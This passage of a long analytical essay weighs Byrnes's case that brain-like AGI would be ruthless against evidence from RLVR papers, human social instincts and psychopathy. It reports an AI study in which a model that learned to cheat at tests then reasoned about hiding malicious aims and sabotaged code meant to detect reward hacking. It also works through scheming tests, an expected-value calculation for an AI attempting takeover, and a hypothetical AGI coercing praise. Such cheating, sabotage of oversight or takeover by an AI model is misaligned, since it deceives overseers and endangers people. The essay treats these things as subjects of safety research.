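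Training can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves one 90 percent of the time and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 2 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

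A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand for some of the hardest problems. On one mathematics test, the base model had found the right answer to 25 very hard questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt also reasoned correctly. For only two problems, they also calculated how probable the trained model's solutions were according to the base model, and found that they resembled solutions the base model was already likely to write.

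Models can gain new abilities from distillation, in which developers train a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model even at large *k*. Distillation is a form of imitation, so this result also supports Byrnes, though he wrote in *Foom & Doom 2* that he wasn't sure how much to trust the paper's figures.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefits of reinforcement learning without further training. They took the probability that a base model gives to each complete answer and raised it to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as probable as another became sixteen times as probable.

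Sharpening whole answers differs from the usual "low-temperature" method, which sharpens each token as the model writes it. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 40 percent and two others 30 percent each, and those two begin with the same word. Sharpening whole answers raises the first answer to 61 percent, but sharpening word by word lowers it to 16 percent, because the other two answers together give their opening word a probability of 60 percent, which sharpening then increases.

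A program can't list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened probabilities in steps:

1. The base model writes a block of text.
2. The program picks a random point in what the model has written so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the two versions. It tends to keep the one that the base model considers more probable, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each.
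4. After several rounds of this, the model writes the next block.

They compared the method with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, which they had used to train the same models on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved in a single attempt.

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
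| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the Qwen model on mathematics, the method achieved 87 percent of the improvement that GRPO did. Low temperature alone achieved 67 percent, so much of what this model learned from the training was to choose its most probable words. The programming comparison is less fair because the GRPO model was trained only on mathematics. The method also requires the model to generate nearly nine times as many tokens for each answer.

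In the third paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in reasoning models' solutions into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each type they found a vector, a list of numbers that produces that kind of reasoning when added to the base model's internal activations. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, its activations determined which vector to add.

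For models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76 percent of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model by steering only about 5 to 12 percent of the tokens. For distilled models, it closed 11 percent of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, whereas distillation gives it new ones.

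But knowing when to do something can be a large part of a skill. A novice chess player may know every move a master makes, but not when to make it. The hybrid also needed the reasoning model throughout to make those decisions. The result was much weaker for QwQ-32B, a model that had been through both kinds of training. There, the hybrid closed only about 20 percent of the gap. The leading companies combine several kinds of training, so their models may resemble QwQ-32B more than the models trained purely by reinforcement.

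### Newer results on both sides

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that pass@256 can fall even while a model is learning to solve new problems. RLVR usually gives the model about eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, a reasonable estimate of the model's success rate per attempt is 1/8, which already makes its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts indistinguishable from 100 percent. Further training on that problem can't raise this figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which may leave it unable to solve some other problems. Most of the training goes to problems of this kind, so these losses can outweigh the gains from newly solved problems.

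In one run, the model's average pass@1 on two difficult tests (the share of problems it solves in a single attempt) rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent between the fifth and the twentieth round of training on the same problems. Its pass@256 (the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent over the same period. Stopping after the fifth round would have kept nearly all of the gain in pass@1 and avoided much of the loss in pass@256.

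Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of these during ordinary training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. So the decline that Yue and colleagues found comes at least partly from how people run RLVR, and doesn't show that RLVR can never extend what a model can do.

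The newly solved problems may not count against Byrnes. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77 percent of the time, so the problem would probably look unsolvable in this experiment. Byrnes gives the pretrained model in his example the same one-in-a-thousand success rate. If training raised that rate to 30 percent, Chen and colleagues would call the result a new ability, and Byrnes would call it selection. They disagree mainly about how rare a behaviour must be before it counts as new.

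Other papers from 2026 disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that RLVR is safest when correct answers are already fairly common, and that a model can lose the ability to solve problems it previously solved only through repeated sampling. It proposes protecting the base model's behaviour on those problems and training normally on the rest. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that RLVR improves arithmetic by changing the probabilities of a model's final outputs, while leaving its internal representations of errors largely unchanged. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can go beyond its base if the training problems are suitably sequenced.

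The evidence favours selection for small models on short problems with a single reward at the end. One would most expect selection there, because a model given eight attempts can learn only from what it manages to do in them. Training could still, in principle, build a new skill in many stages, each making the next likely enough for the model to try. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training, better exploration or long interactions with an environment would take a model beyond what its base model can do. The companies' largest systems have had far more reinforcement learning than any model in these papers, so Byrnes's description may already fit them less well.

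### When cheating spreads

Even if reinforcement learning only selects among existing behaviours, it may select more of them than its designers intended. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat at programming tasks, such as making the test program stop early and report success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in programming environments where such cheats worked, chosen from those used in Anthropic's own training runs.

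As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide malicious aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of trials. Ordinary RLHF then made it behave well in conversations like those used in RLHF, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

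One remedy was to add a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The likely explanation is that people in human text who cheat against the rules tend to do other bad things too, so a model that learns to cheat becomes more like them in general. Cheating with permission does not suggest bad character, so learning to do it affects the model's other behaviour less.

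This experiment shows that rewarding one kind of dishonesty can produce others, including attempts to weaken oversight. But if the explanation is right, it doesn't confirm Byrnes's fourth premise, that a taste for small violations grows into something worse. The misbehaviour would have spread through associations that the model had absorbed from text. A brain-like AGI wouldn't acquire its behaviour that way, so it could read that cheats are often cruel without becoming crueller itself.

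Inoculation may not carry over to brain-like agents either. A critic learns from the reward, and a cheat that passes the tests earns the same reward with or without permission. A brain-like agent might learn to cheat only where it had permission, but nothing in the inoculated training would teach it to dislike cheating elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues' result is therefore important for the safety of language models but provides little evidence for or against the theory of brain-like AGI.

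Hopman and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on language models rarely schemed, even when their situation gave them a reason to. This fits Byrnes's view of current models and counts against the view that they already have hidden ambitions. How strong this evidence is depends on whether the agents believed the opportunities were real, because a schemer that suspected a test would also behave well. Complying only under observation did become common in *Training Natural Schemers*, but the researchers had first given the model motives that they expected to lead to it.

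### How far the evidence carries over

Byrnes considers good behaviour in language models weak evidence about brain-like AGI, because he attributes it to pretraining. To be consistent, he should be equally cautious about their bad behaviour, since models can also learn to lie from text. The main test of his theory is whether models become more deceptive as reinforcement learning shapes more of their behaviour, as his theory implies they should.

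Ryan Greenblatt questions how sharply the two kinds of AI will be divided. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he wrote that if an approach like MuZero's becomes dominant, he expects developers to reach it gradually, probably by using language models as components. He agrees that the two can be very different from a safety point of view, but he thinks RLHF, methods for inspecting networks, and methods for controlling untrusted AI would transfer straightforwardly from one to the other.

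If he is right, researchers will have intermediate systems to study, and today's results will lose their relevance gradually. Today's methods might still stop working. RLHF works on language models partly because they start out with a lot of decent behaviour to select, and Byrnes thinks using a reward to build behaviour from nothing is a different task. Methods for inspecting networks seem more likely to transfer, because they depend less on where the behaviour came from.

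### Three results that would confuse Byrnes

A commenter under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind if models were still not ruthless once reinforcement learning dominated their training. Byrnes answered that people usually mean by this that companies spend more computing power on RLVR than on pretraining. He would want to see RLVR matter so much that the effects of pretraining had become irrelevant. He then listed three results that would leave him confused, with different degrees of confidence:

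1. He would "definitely" be confused by the case already mentioned, a model that RLVR alone had trained and that wasn't ruthless.
2. He would "probably" be confused if a model had been through so much RLVR that its chain of thought was unrecognisable in any language, and it still wasn't ruthless.
3. He would "maybe" be confused if papers like those of Yue and colleagues, Karan and Du, and Venhoff and colleagues stopped appearing, and researchers instead found results that the base model would have had only about a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing, even with the cleverest sampling.

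He stresses that being confused is weaker than changing his mind, because he might find an explanation on reflection. He also says he could probably make a stronger prediction if he spent more time on the question. The list is still useful, because without it almost any good behaviour by a language model could be attributed to pretraining.

The first test is the clearest but also the hardest to run. In Byrnes's example, an untrained network has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing the proof, so it would never earn a reward or begin to learn. A company would need either a much better algorithm or a long series of tasks, starting with an almost trivial one. People have trained game-playing agents from scratch, but those agents are too limited for it to make sense to ask whether they care about anyone.

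The second test could happen without anybody planning it, since developers who reward only correct answers have no particular reason to keep the model's reasoning readable. But the result would be harder to judge if nobody could read the chain of thought, because researchers would have to rely on the model's behaviour and on methods for inspecting its activations. Good behaviour alone wouldn't rule out scheming, since a scheming model could also behave well during testing.

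The third test is hard to settle even though a base model gives an exact probability to any text, because every long text is improbable. If a base model gives each token of a solution a probability of 90 percent on average, a solution of 10,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸, even though its individual tokens are likely. Researchers would need the total probability of all correct solutions, including ones nobody has thought of, and they can't add those up. Repeated sampling can show that a success rate is one in a thousand, or perhaps one in a million, but it can't distinguish 10⁻²⁰ from 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Byrnes's "maybe" is therefore sensible, since even a striking new result might leave people arguing about whether the base model could have found it.

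## Why most people are not ruthless

People are harder for Byrnes to explain than language models, because he can't attribute their kindness to imitative learning. He thinks people learn by reinforcement and pursue outcomes, so if that combination makes a mind ruthless, most people should be ruthless. His *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) describes the resulting culture clash between those who expect powerful AIs to be ruthless and those who point out that neither people nor language models behave like that.

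He answers that human rewards aren't behaviourist, because evolution gave people innate drives that reward them for what they believe about other people's feelings. But he needs evidence that such drives exist, because otherwise he has only given a name to the fact that people are often kind.

### Learning a fact and acquiring a wish

Suppose Maya sees her friend Ahmed in a long queue, looking fed up. Her cortex learns by predicting what comes next and correcting its mistakes, and this is how she can tell that Ahmed is waiting and unhappy about it. A pickpocket watching the same queue learns the same facts and concludes that Ahmed is distracted. Prediction alone doesn't make either of them want Ahmed to feel better. In Byrnes's theory, Maya comes to want this only if thinking about Ahmed's mood brings her a reward or a penalty.

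It isn't obvious how it could, because the Steering Subsystem, the innate part of the brain that issues rewards, has no innate concept of queues or of Ahmed. The cortex learned those concepts from scratch and stores them as patterns without labels, so the genes can't specify in advance which pattern will mean "Ahmed is unhappy". Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

### From a face to a reward

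Byrnes first published a solution in 2024, and the latest version is a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). In Maya's case it would work like this:

1. Innate detectors in her brainstem respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They set off a signal that Byrnes now calls the social attention reflex.
2. A learning system in her brain finds out which thoughts tend to come just before this signal. Afterwards, merely thinking about Ahmed can set it off, even when he is far away.
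3. For a fraction of a second, the reflex turns her attention towards Ahmed and away from her own body. The part of her cortex that represents feelings normally has to match what her body is feeling. Now it settles on whatever feeling fits Ahmed, which is annoyance.
4. Another learning system has spent her life matching the thought of a feeling to the feeling itself. It reports displeasure. Because the social attention reflex is active, the Steering Subsystem treats this as somebody else's displeasure.
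5. The Steering Subsystem issues a penalty. Maya's critic learns from it, and she comes to like plans that would cheer Ahmed up.

Two further signals determine the size and direction of the reward. One records whether Maya feels that Ahmed is a friend or an enemy. The other is her physiological arousal, the brief jump in alertness when she notices him, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Leaving out the details, the reward is roughly

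r = a × f × p,

where *a* is arousal, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *p* is how pleased the other person seems to be. If Ahmed's mood is −0.5, Maya's arousal is 0.4 and *f* is 1, she gets a penalty of 0.2. If he were an enemy with *f* at −1, she would get a reward of 0.2 and enjoy his bad luck. Byrnes adds arousal because people react more strongly to their boss's mood than to a neighbour's, even if they like both equally.

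This reward is non-behaviourist because *p* depends on what Maya believes. A stranger behind Ahmed in the queue might act exactly as Maya does but get no penalty, because he hasn't noticed anyone's mood.

Byrnes says in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that he is less confident about the later parts of his theory. He is very sure of the first two steps, feels "pretty good" about the shifts of attention, and describes the specific circuit as speculative and oversimplified at best. Nobody has found the neurons that would represent friend and enemy. He cites experiments in which rats freed other rats from a restraint, but only rats they felt friendly towards. The formula would predict this, but he concedes that the rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which would not require them to read its feelings.

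### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, based on whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about you.

| | They are thinking about you | They are not thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval Reward | Sympathy Reward |
| Enemy | Provocation Reward | Schadenfreude Reward |

Sympathy Reward makes Maya want Ahmed to be happy, and Approval Reward makes her want him to be happy when he thinks of her. Byrnes believes one circuit can produce both wishes because it tends to be most active when the other person is thinking about you. Eye contact activates it strongly, and someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you. The same is true of someone who walks up and says hello. So your brain often registers how others feel when their feelings are about you.

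The two wishes can still differ in strength. Byrnes imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts reliably to anyone who speaks to her. Her circuit would be active mostly when others were thinking about her, so she would learn to care more about admiration than about other people's welfare.

Approval Reward matters more for the argument about scheming, because Byrnes thinks it pushes people towards obeying norms even in secret, at least in the short term, though perhaps only slightly. If only actual disapproval hurt, people should learn to hide whatever others disapprove of. But Byrnes argues in *Social drives 2* (2025) that merely imagining disapproval can bring a penalty. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which may make you anxious even if you are certain that the spider can't get out. Similarly, someone who is certain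 that nobody will find out about a theft may still feel bad, because the situation resembles others in which people did find out.

People also reward themselves. Someone whose friends admire honesty can feel a little pride by imagining how they would look to those friends at that moment. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, until the traits their friends admire become part of how they see themselves. Such a person wants to be honest and would resist becoming less honest.

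But these drives don't make people reliably kind. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and looking away is often easier than helping. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, or unimportant, or doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away, and he attributes the attention partly to the wish to be seen as compassionate. The desire for approval can also go wrong, since powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers, whose praise is pleasant, and the flatterers crave the approval of someone important. Human social drives are open to a kind of specification gaming, in which people remove the unpleasant feeling without fixing the problem.

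### What psychopathy suggests

If kindness comes from particular drives, some people should lack them and still be able to reason. Psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes shallow emotions, little guilt and a readiness to exploit others, looks like such a case. A 2021 review in *Frontiers in Psychology* by Ana Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 15 studies, covering more than 11,000 adults in total, and estimated that 4.5 percent of adults are psychopathic. The estimate was 1.2 percent in studies that used the most established clinical checklist. Both figures are well below the 10 percent that a commenter under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* gave for sociopaths, a looser term. The estimates also depend on the cutoff researchers choose, since psychopathic traits vary by degree.

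Byrnes suggests that the underlying cause is low physiological arousal. In the formula, a value of *a* near zero shrinks all four social rewards but leaves hunger at its normal strength, because hunger doesn't depend on *a*. He uses this to explain the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that sociopaths often play for pity. Playing for pity is an effective way to get things, and someone with hardly any Approval Reward doesn't share most people's dislike of looking pitiful.

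Laboratory results fit Byrnes's general picture better than this particular explanation. In 1997, James Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 other prisoners and measured how much they sweated, a standard sign of arousal. The psychopathic men reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but just as much to threatening pictures. A general shortage of arousal should have weakened both reactions. The problem seems specific to distress, which would put the fault elsewhere in his circuit.

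Harma Meffert and colleagues found something similar with brain scans in 2013. While watching films of hands touching or hurting each other, psychopathic offenders showed less activity than other men in the brain regions that are active during one's own actions and feelings. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference became much smaller. So these men could apparently simulate other people's feelings but didn't do it automatically. This is what one would expect if the involuntary reflex that Byrnes's theory relies on were weak in them. However, both studies were small, and their results could also fit other theories of empathy.

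Genes also seem to matter. In a 2005 study of British twins, Essi Viding and colleagues estimated that genetic differences accounted for about two thirds of the gap between seven-year-olds with very callous traits and other children. This makes it unlikely that upbringing alone determines who becomes kind. But genes could act in many ways, so the estimate isn't evidence for one brain circuit over another.

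Psychopathy supports Byrnes's point that a mind with human intelligence needn't care about anybody. It is a less reliable guide to how a ruthless AGI would behave, because many psychopathic people are impulsive and plan badly, whereas the AGI he fears would be patient.

### Whether empathy would arise anyway

Several researchers think evolution didn't need a special circuit to produce empathy. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy is a natural result of learning to predict reward. A brain learns that its own pain is bad, and it comes to treat other people's pain as bad too because the situations are similar. If this is right, a brain-like AGI might develop some empathy without anyone designing it in.

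Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things. Tofu and feta look alike, for example, but people have quite different opinions of them. The mathematics of the critic supports this. Suppose one's own pain always brings a reward of −8 and another person's pain brings 0. A critic that adds up a weight for "somebody is in pain" and a weight for "that somebody is me" will learn 0 for the first and −8 for the second. Empathy might appear early on, before the critic distinguishes the two situations, but further learning would remove it.

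Byrnes's own circuit would have the same problem if it never stopped learning. He avoids this by proposing that the system in step 4 learns only while a person is attending to their own body, and not during the brief moments when it is reading someone else's feelings. It therefore never learns that Ahmed's annoyance doesn't hurt Maya. The solution is clever, but it is one of the parts of the theory with the least direct evidence.

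### Shard theory

Pope and Turner published the fullest alternative, shard theory, in 2022. Much like Byrnes, they assume that the cortex learns almost everything and that innate rewards are fairly simple. A shard is a group of learned computations that influences decisions in situations like those where it led to reward.

They illustrate this with a baby who likes juice. At first, the sugar strengthens only a tendency to grab a juice pouch within reach. As the baby learns more about the world, the juice shard begins to influence plans, such as crawling to the room where the juice was last time. Other shards form around toys, parents and friends. An adult has many shards and makes decisions through something like bargaining between them.

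Pope and Turner use this to explain why altruism depends so much on the situation. Someone might ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, yet never give the price of a suit to a charity that saves children abroad. The sight of the child activates shards that a letter from the charity doesn't.

This account would explain kindness roughly as follows. A parent brings milk, warmth and relief, so the baby comes to value the parent's presence, then the parent's smile, and later the happiness of other people. The reward never has to refer to anyone's feelings. The account also suggests that an AI trained on simple rewards could end up with many values, some of them kind, and wouldn't necessarily pursue a single goal at everyone else's expense.

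Byrnes accepts much of the mechanism but doubts that the kindness would last. In *Social drives 1*, he says that because the brain never stops learning, a desire persists only if it captures a real pattern in the reward function. Adults no longer get milk from their parents, so if milk had been the only reason to love them, the love should have faded, as the empathy in the example above would.

A defender of shard theory has two good replies. First, being nice is rewarded in almost every community, so the habit would still be reinforced long after the milk had stopped. Second, someone who loves their parents doesn't want to stop loving them, and a person with foresight can protect values they already have, as Byrnes himself says of the person who refuses an addictive drug.

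The first reply better explains why people act kindly than why they care about others. If people stayed kind only because others responded well, they would learn to stop when nobody could respond, which is the same lesson as "do not get caught". The second reply is stronger, but it applies only once a person has a value and can foresee losing it. Small children have little foresight, so their values would have to survive years of learning before they could protect them. Shard theory can probably explain much of the variety in what people care about, but an innate social reward more easily explains why caring about others is so common.

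Even if shard theory is right about people, whether it is reassuring about AI depends on the AI's training history. A baby gets its reward through the people who look after it, whereas an AGI rewarded for passing tests would form shards around whatever helped it pass.

### Reliable drives and better tools

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Belrose and Pope treat people's innate rewards as a reason for optimism about AI. These rewards give nearly everyone certain motives, including love for their children, empathy with friends and a desire for revenge on those who harm them. This happened even though evolution cannot inspect individual brains. AI developers can read every number in a neural network, and their training method, gradient descent, calculates how to change each one to make a desired output more likely. If crude rewards work so reliably on people, they argue, these more precise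 methods should work at least as well on AI.

Pope also doubts that AI needs the habitual suspicion used in computer security. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he points out that most fields, including raising children, do without it.

Belrose and Pope are right that rewards can instil values reliably, and Byrnes's argument depends on this too. Byrnes replies that nobody knows which rewards to use. Parents can be trusting because their children are born with social drives, whereas a brain-like AGI would have whatever drives its programmers wrote.

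He also thinks that reading a network's numbers is much less useful than it sounds. In the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagines an AGI whose knowledge consists of ten million unlabelled concepts and a billion connections between them. One connection might record that node 1984357 implies node 9238572 with strength 0.16209, and nobody reading the list would know that this means a certain brand of tyre often goes with a certain style of hubcap. A plan would be a few thousand such numbers, and the list would keep changing as the AGI learned. Gradient descent doesn't remove the difficulty, because it can only make an AGI better at something developers know how to measure. To train honesty itself, they would first have to learn how to measure it, and for now they can only measure whether behaviour looks honest.

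Even human reliability might not be good enough for AI. If 1.2 percent of people are psychopathic, about one person in 83 is, and the other 82 can usually restrain that person. A million copies of one AGI would all have the same character, so if one were ruthless, there might be no kind majority to restrain it.

### Incentives to cooperate

Matthew Barnett, a former Epoch AI researcher, puts less weight on kindness. People mostly deal peacefully with strangers they don't love, because they gain more from trade than from theft and because laws punish violence. For the same reasons, he expects AIs with different goals from ours to find that compromise serves them better than war. In 2024, he proposed giving AIs some legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose.

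Byrnes thinks incentives can't fully explain human behaviour, and illustrates this with a thought experiment. Alice, a retired hospice nurse, is alone with her dying daughter Beth in a house cut off by a blizzard. Beth will die before anyone can arrive. Alice can torture her out of curiosity, leave her and wash the dishes, or comfort her. Nobody will ever know which she chose. Byrnes predicts that more than 90 percent of people in Alice's position would comfort Beth. The commenter he was debating agreed that such caring exists, but thought it weak compared with incentives. The commenter said that parents have a special instinct towards their children, and that many people decide not to look after their ageing parents.

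Barnett and Byrnes are probably both right. The example shows that people can care without any incentive, but most of economic life doesn't depend on love. Barnett's argument is also compatible with Byrnes's claim about what an AI would want, since a ruthless agent will trade for as long as trading serves its goals best. Suppose cooperation would give an AI 60 percent of some resource. If it attempted a takeover, it would get the whole resource if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, and it would lose the equivalent of 20 percent either way. It would prefer a takeover if the chance of success were above 80 percent. Laws and armies can keep that chance low for a person or a weak AI, but they would be less effective against an AI much more capable than the people opposing it.

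Another commenter suggested that other agents would notice which AIs were ruthless and refuse to deal with them, so ruthless AIs would do damage but never gain enough power to take control. Byrnes answers that he expects all superintelligences to be ruthless, which would leave no coalition of kind AIs to exclude them. He adds that ruthless AIs could still cooperate with their own copies if they all wanted the same state of the world, rather than each wanting something for itself. A ruthless AI could also act cooperatively as long as that benefited it. The commenter thought that AIs might detect this by studying one another's behaviour closely. If they could, incentives would protect people for longer, but only if some of the AIs doing the studying had a reason to protect people.

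### Choosing trustworthy partners

The most direct challenge to Byrnes comes from a commenter who argued that others would see through a person who only pretended to care. The commenter thinks evolution made people kind because caring sincerely was therefore an advantage. Likewise, the best way to convince a cult of your commitment is to become a true believer. Deceivers became more skilful over time, but so did the people judging them, so most people aren't sociopaths. The commenter thinks similar selection would probably work on AI, whatever the details of its reward circuits. Overseers would even have an advantage over people judging each other, because they could watch everything an AI did, look inside it and rerun the same situation with changes.

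Byrnes answers that a clever enough ruthless agent can copy any winning strategy, an argument he calls strategy-stealing. He applies it to evolution by imagining a very clever person who wants only to have as many grandchildren as possible. If falling in love helps people have grandchildren, this person can act just as someone in love would, and so should have at least as many.

He acknowledges that this argument seems to prove too much, since evolution did produce love. He gives two reasons why evolution didn't produce the schemer instead. It can't build a desire for grandchildren as such into a brain, and people aren't good enough at long-term planning for such scheming to succeed. He thinks neither limit would apply to a powerful AI in training, which could work out what its overseers reward.

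The argument is sound only if the partner judges behaviour. Suppose a sincere partnership is worth 10 to each person, and a schemer who gets into one can make it worth 15. If people recognise a schemer in advance with probability *q* and turn them away, scheming is worth 15(1 − *q*) on average, which is less than 10 whenever *q* is above one third. A blush or a tone of voice may reveal a person's feelings involuntarily, and a schemer can't produce such signals at will. Byrnes's assumption that nobody can read the AI's mind is therefore very important. He doubts that rerunning situations would help, because a clever AI would recognise which were real.

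The commenter's comparison is also weak because evolution selected among reward functions, while AI training normally keeps the one the programmers chose and changes what the AI learns from it. People with different innate drives left different numbers of descendants, so selection for trustworthy behaviour could have given people an innate liking for their friends. Ordinary training has no such variation in reward functions to select from. Developers could try many reward functions and keep the ones that produced trustworthy AIs, which would be closer to what evolution did, but they would still need a way to tell a trustworthy AI from a good imitation.

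### A body and a childhood

Byrnes may be right about the drives, but he allows that kindness might also depend on a human body and upbringing, which he thinks developers couldn't feasibly give an AI.

His own theory gives reasons to take this worry seriously. Maya can read Ahmed's annoyance because she has often been annoyed herself. The system that recognises feelings learned to do so from her own body, so an AI that had never felt anything like pain or fear might be unable to recognise them in others. Her reflexes respond to faces and eye contact, and she had years of both as a child. It also mattered that for much of that time she was weaker than the people around her and needed their goodwill. An AI that learned a thousand times faster than a child would get through an eighteen-year childhood in under seven days, too quickly for anyone to respond to it as parents and friends respond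 to a child. Nobody knows which of these conditions kindness depends on, so copying the drives into an AI's reward function might not reproduce their effect.

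## Whether a different reward function would solve the problem

Byrnes hopes to understand human drives well enough to write a reward function that responds to an agent's thoughts, so that the agent would find even wanting to deceive someone unpleasant, whether or not anyone found out. He doesn't want programmers to copy human drives wholesale.

When the agent that writes software hides a fault in an obscure corner of a program, the overseer finds it 2 percent of the time, and the average reward for hiding it is 0.78. Suppose the developers add a detector that reads the agent's thoughts and subtracts 2 from the reward whenever it registers an intention to mislead. If the detector recognises the intention 90 percent of the time, the average reward for hiding a fault falls to 0.78 − 1.8 = −1.02. The agent learns to report the fault, although the overseer is no better at finding it.

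Nobody knows how to write such a function for a powerful AGI, and few people are trying. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience. Yet a tiny change to the reward function can completely change what an agent does. If programmers swap the rewards for winning and losing at Othello, the same algorithm becomes superhuman at losing, which takes different skills.

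Byrnes points out in the comments under *Reward Function Design* that programmers have to do more than describe the motive they want. Their code has to find the concept of deception among millions of unlabeled concepts that the AGI has learned for itself.

### Fitting the reward too closely or too loosely

Training gradually shapes an agent's desires to match its reward function, a process Byrnes compares to sculpting. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes how this can go too far or not far enough.

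Over-sculpting means that the agent's desires fit the reward function so well that it exploits the function's errors. If human feedback is part of the reward, for example, an over-sculpted AGI might kidnap people's families to force them to praise it. Under-sculpting means that the desires stop changing before they fit the reward function. Developers might do this on purpose by finding the concept "human flourishing" in the AGI's model of the world, editing the critic to rate it very highly, and blocking any later update that would weaken this desire. The AGI would keep learning facts, but its main desire would stay the same. Byrnes proposed a plan like this in 2023 and has since become more pessimistic about it.

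Byrnes's main worry about the plan is that concepts change as an agent learns. When a person considers whether a strange new way of life counts as flourishing, she imagines it and notices how she feels. An AGI without human drives would have only the associations it had learned, and these could conflict in a new situation. His example is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of the faith, which is helpful in some senses and not in others. One commenter replies that Claude already reasons well about unfamiliar moral questions, using intuitions that come from its training. Byrnes agrees that today's models are basically fine, but he attributes this to imitation, which a brain-like AGI would lack.

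Developers could also stop all changes to the AGI's desires after a certain time. Byrnes thinks this is too crude, because it helps only if the AGI learns the intended motive before the bad one. He is "pretty sure" that it would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", since people visibly react when they catch someone.

He is too confident about the order, which depends on the concepts the agent has at each stage. In the software example, a critic with a single concept of "hiding a fault" learned to rate it at −1.86, so its agent reported every fault. Only a critic that could predict detection learned to make exceptions. If the developers had frozen the first critic, its agent would have kept reporting faults. But they would have needed to know when to freeze it, and a critic frozen that early would not have learned to rate any kind of deception it hadn't yet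 encountered.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a dilemma over whether the reward should keep changing what the AGI wants. If it does, the AGI will eventually reach situations in which the reward no longer measures what its designers meant. If the changes stop, the AGI's old desires will lose their meaning as it discovers new things. He finds both options unacceptable but would mostly choose to let the changes continue, because people already live that way. He hopes the AGI would use foresight to protect the values that mattered to it.

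### Generalising before or after the reward

A second pair of terms describes whether an agent generalises from one situation to another before or after the reward function acts. In downstream generalisation, only the critic generalises, after the reward function has issued its reward. In upstream generalisation, a learned system generalises first and passes its result to the reward function, so a resemblance alone can bring a real reward or penalty. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a person who realises that a confusing remark someone important made an hour ago was a compliment. The person feels pleasure immediately, although nothing outside their head has changed.

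The two kinds are hard to tell apart at any one moment, but they have different long-term effects. Suppose the person who shuts their eyes to avoid seeing a spider has a critic that rates any sign of a spider at −8. If a hidden spider brings no penalty of its own, each encounter moves that rating closer to zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rating is about −0.8 after 22 encounters, and hidden spiders hardly bother the person any more. With upstream generalisation, each encounter brings a new penalty and the fear lasts.

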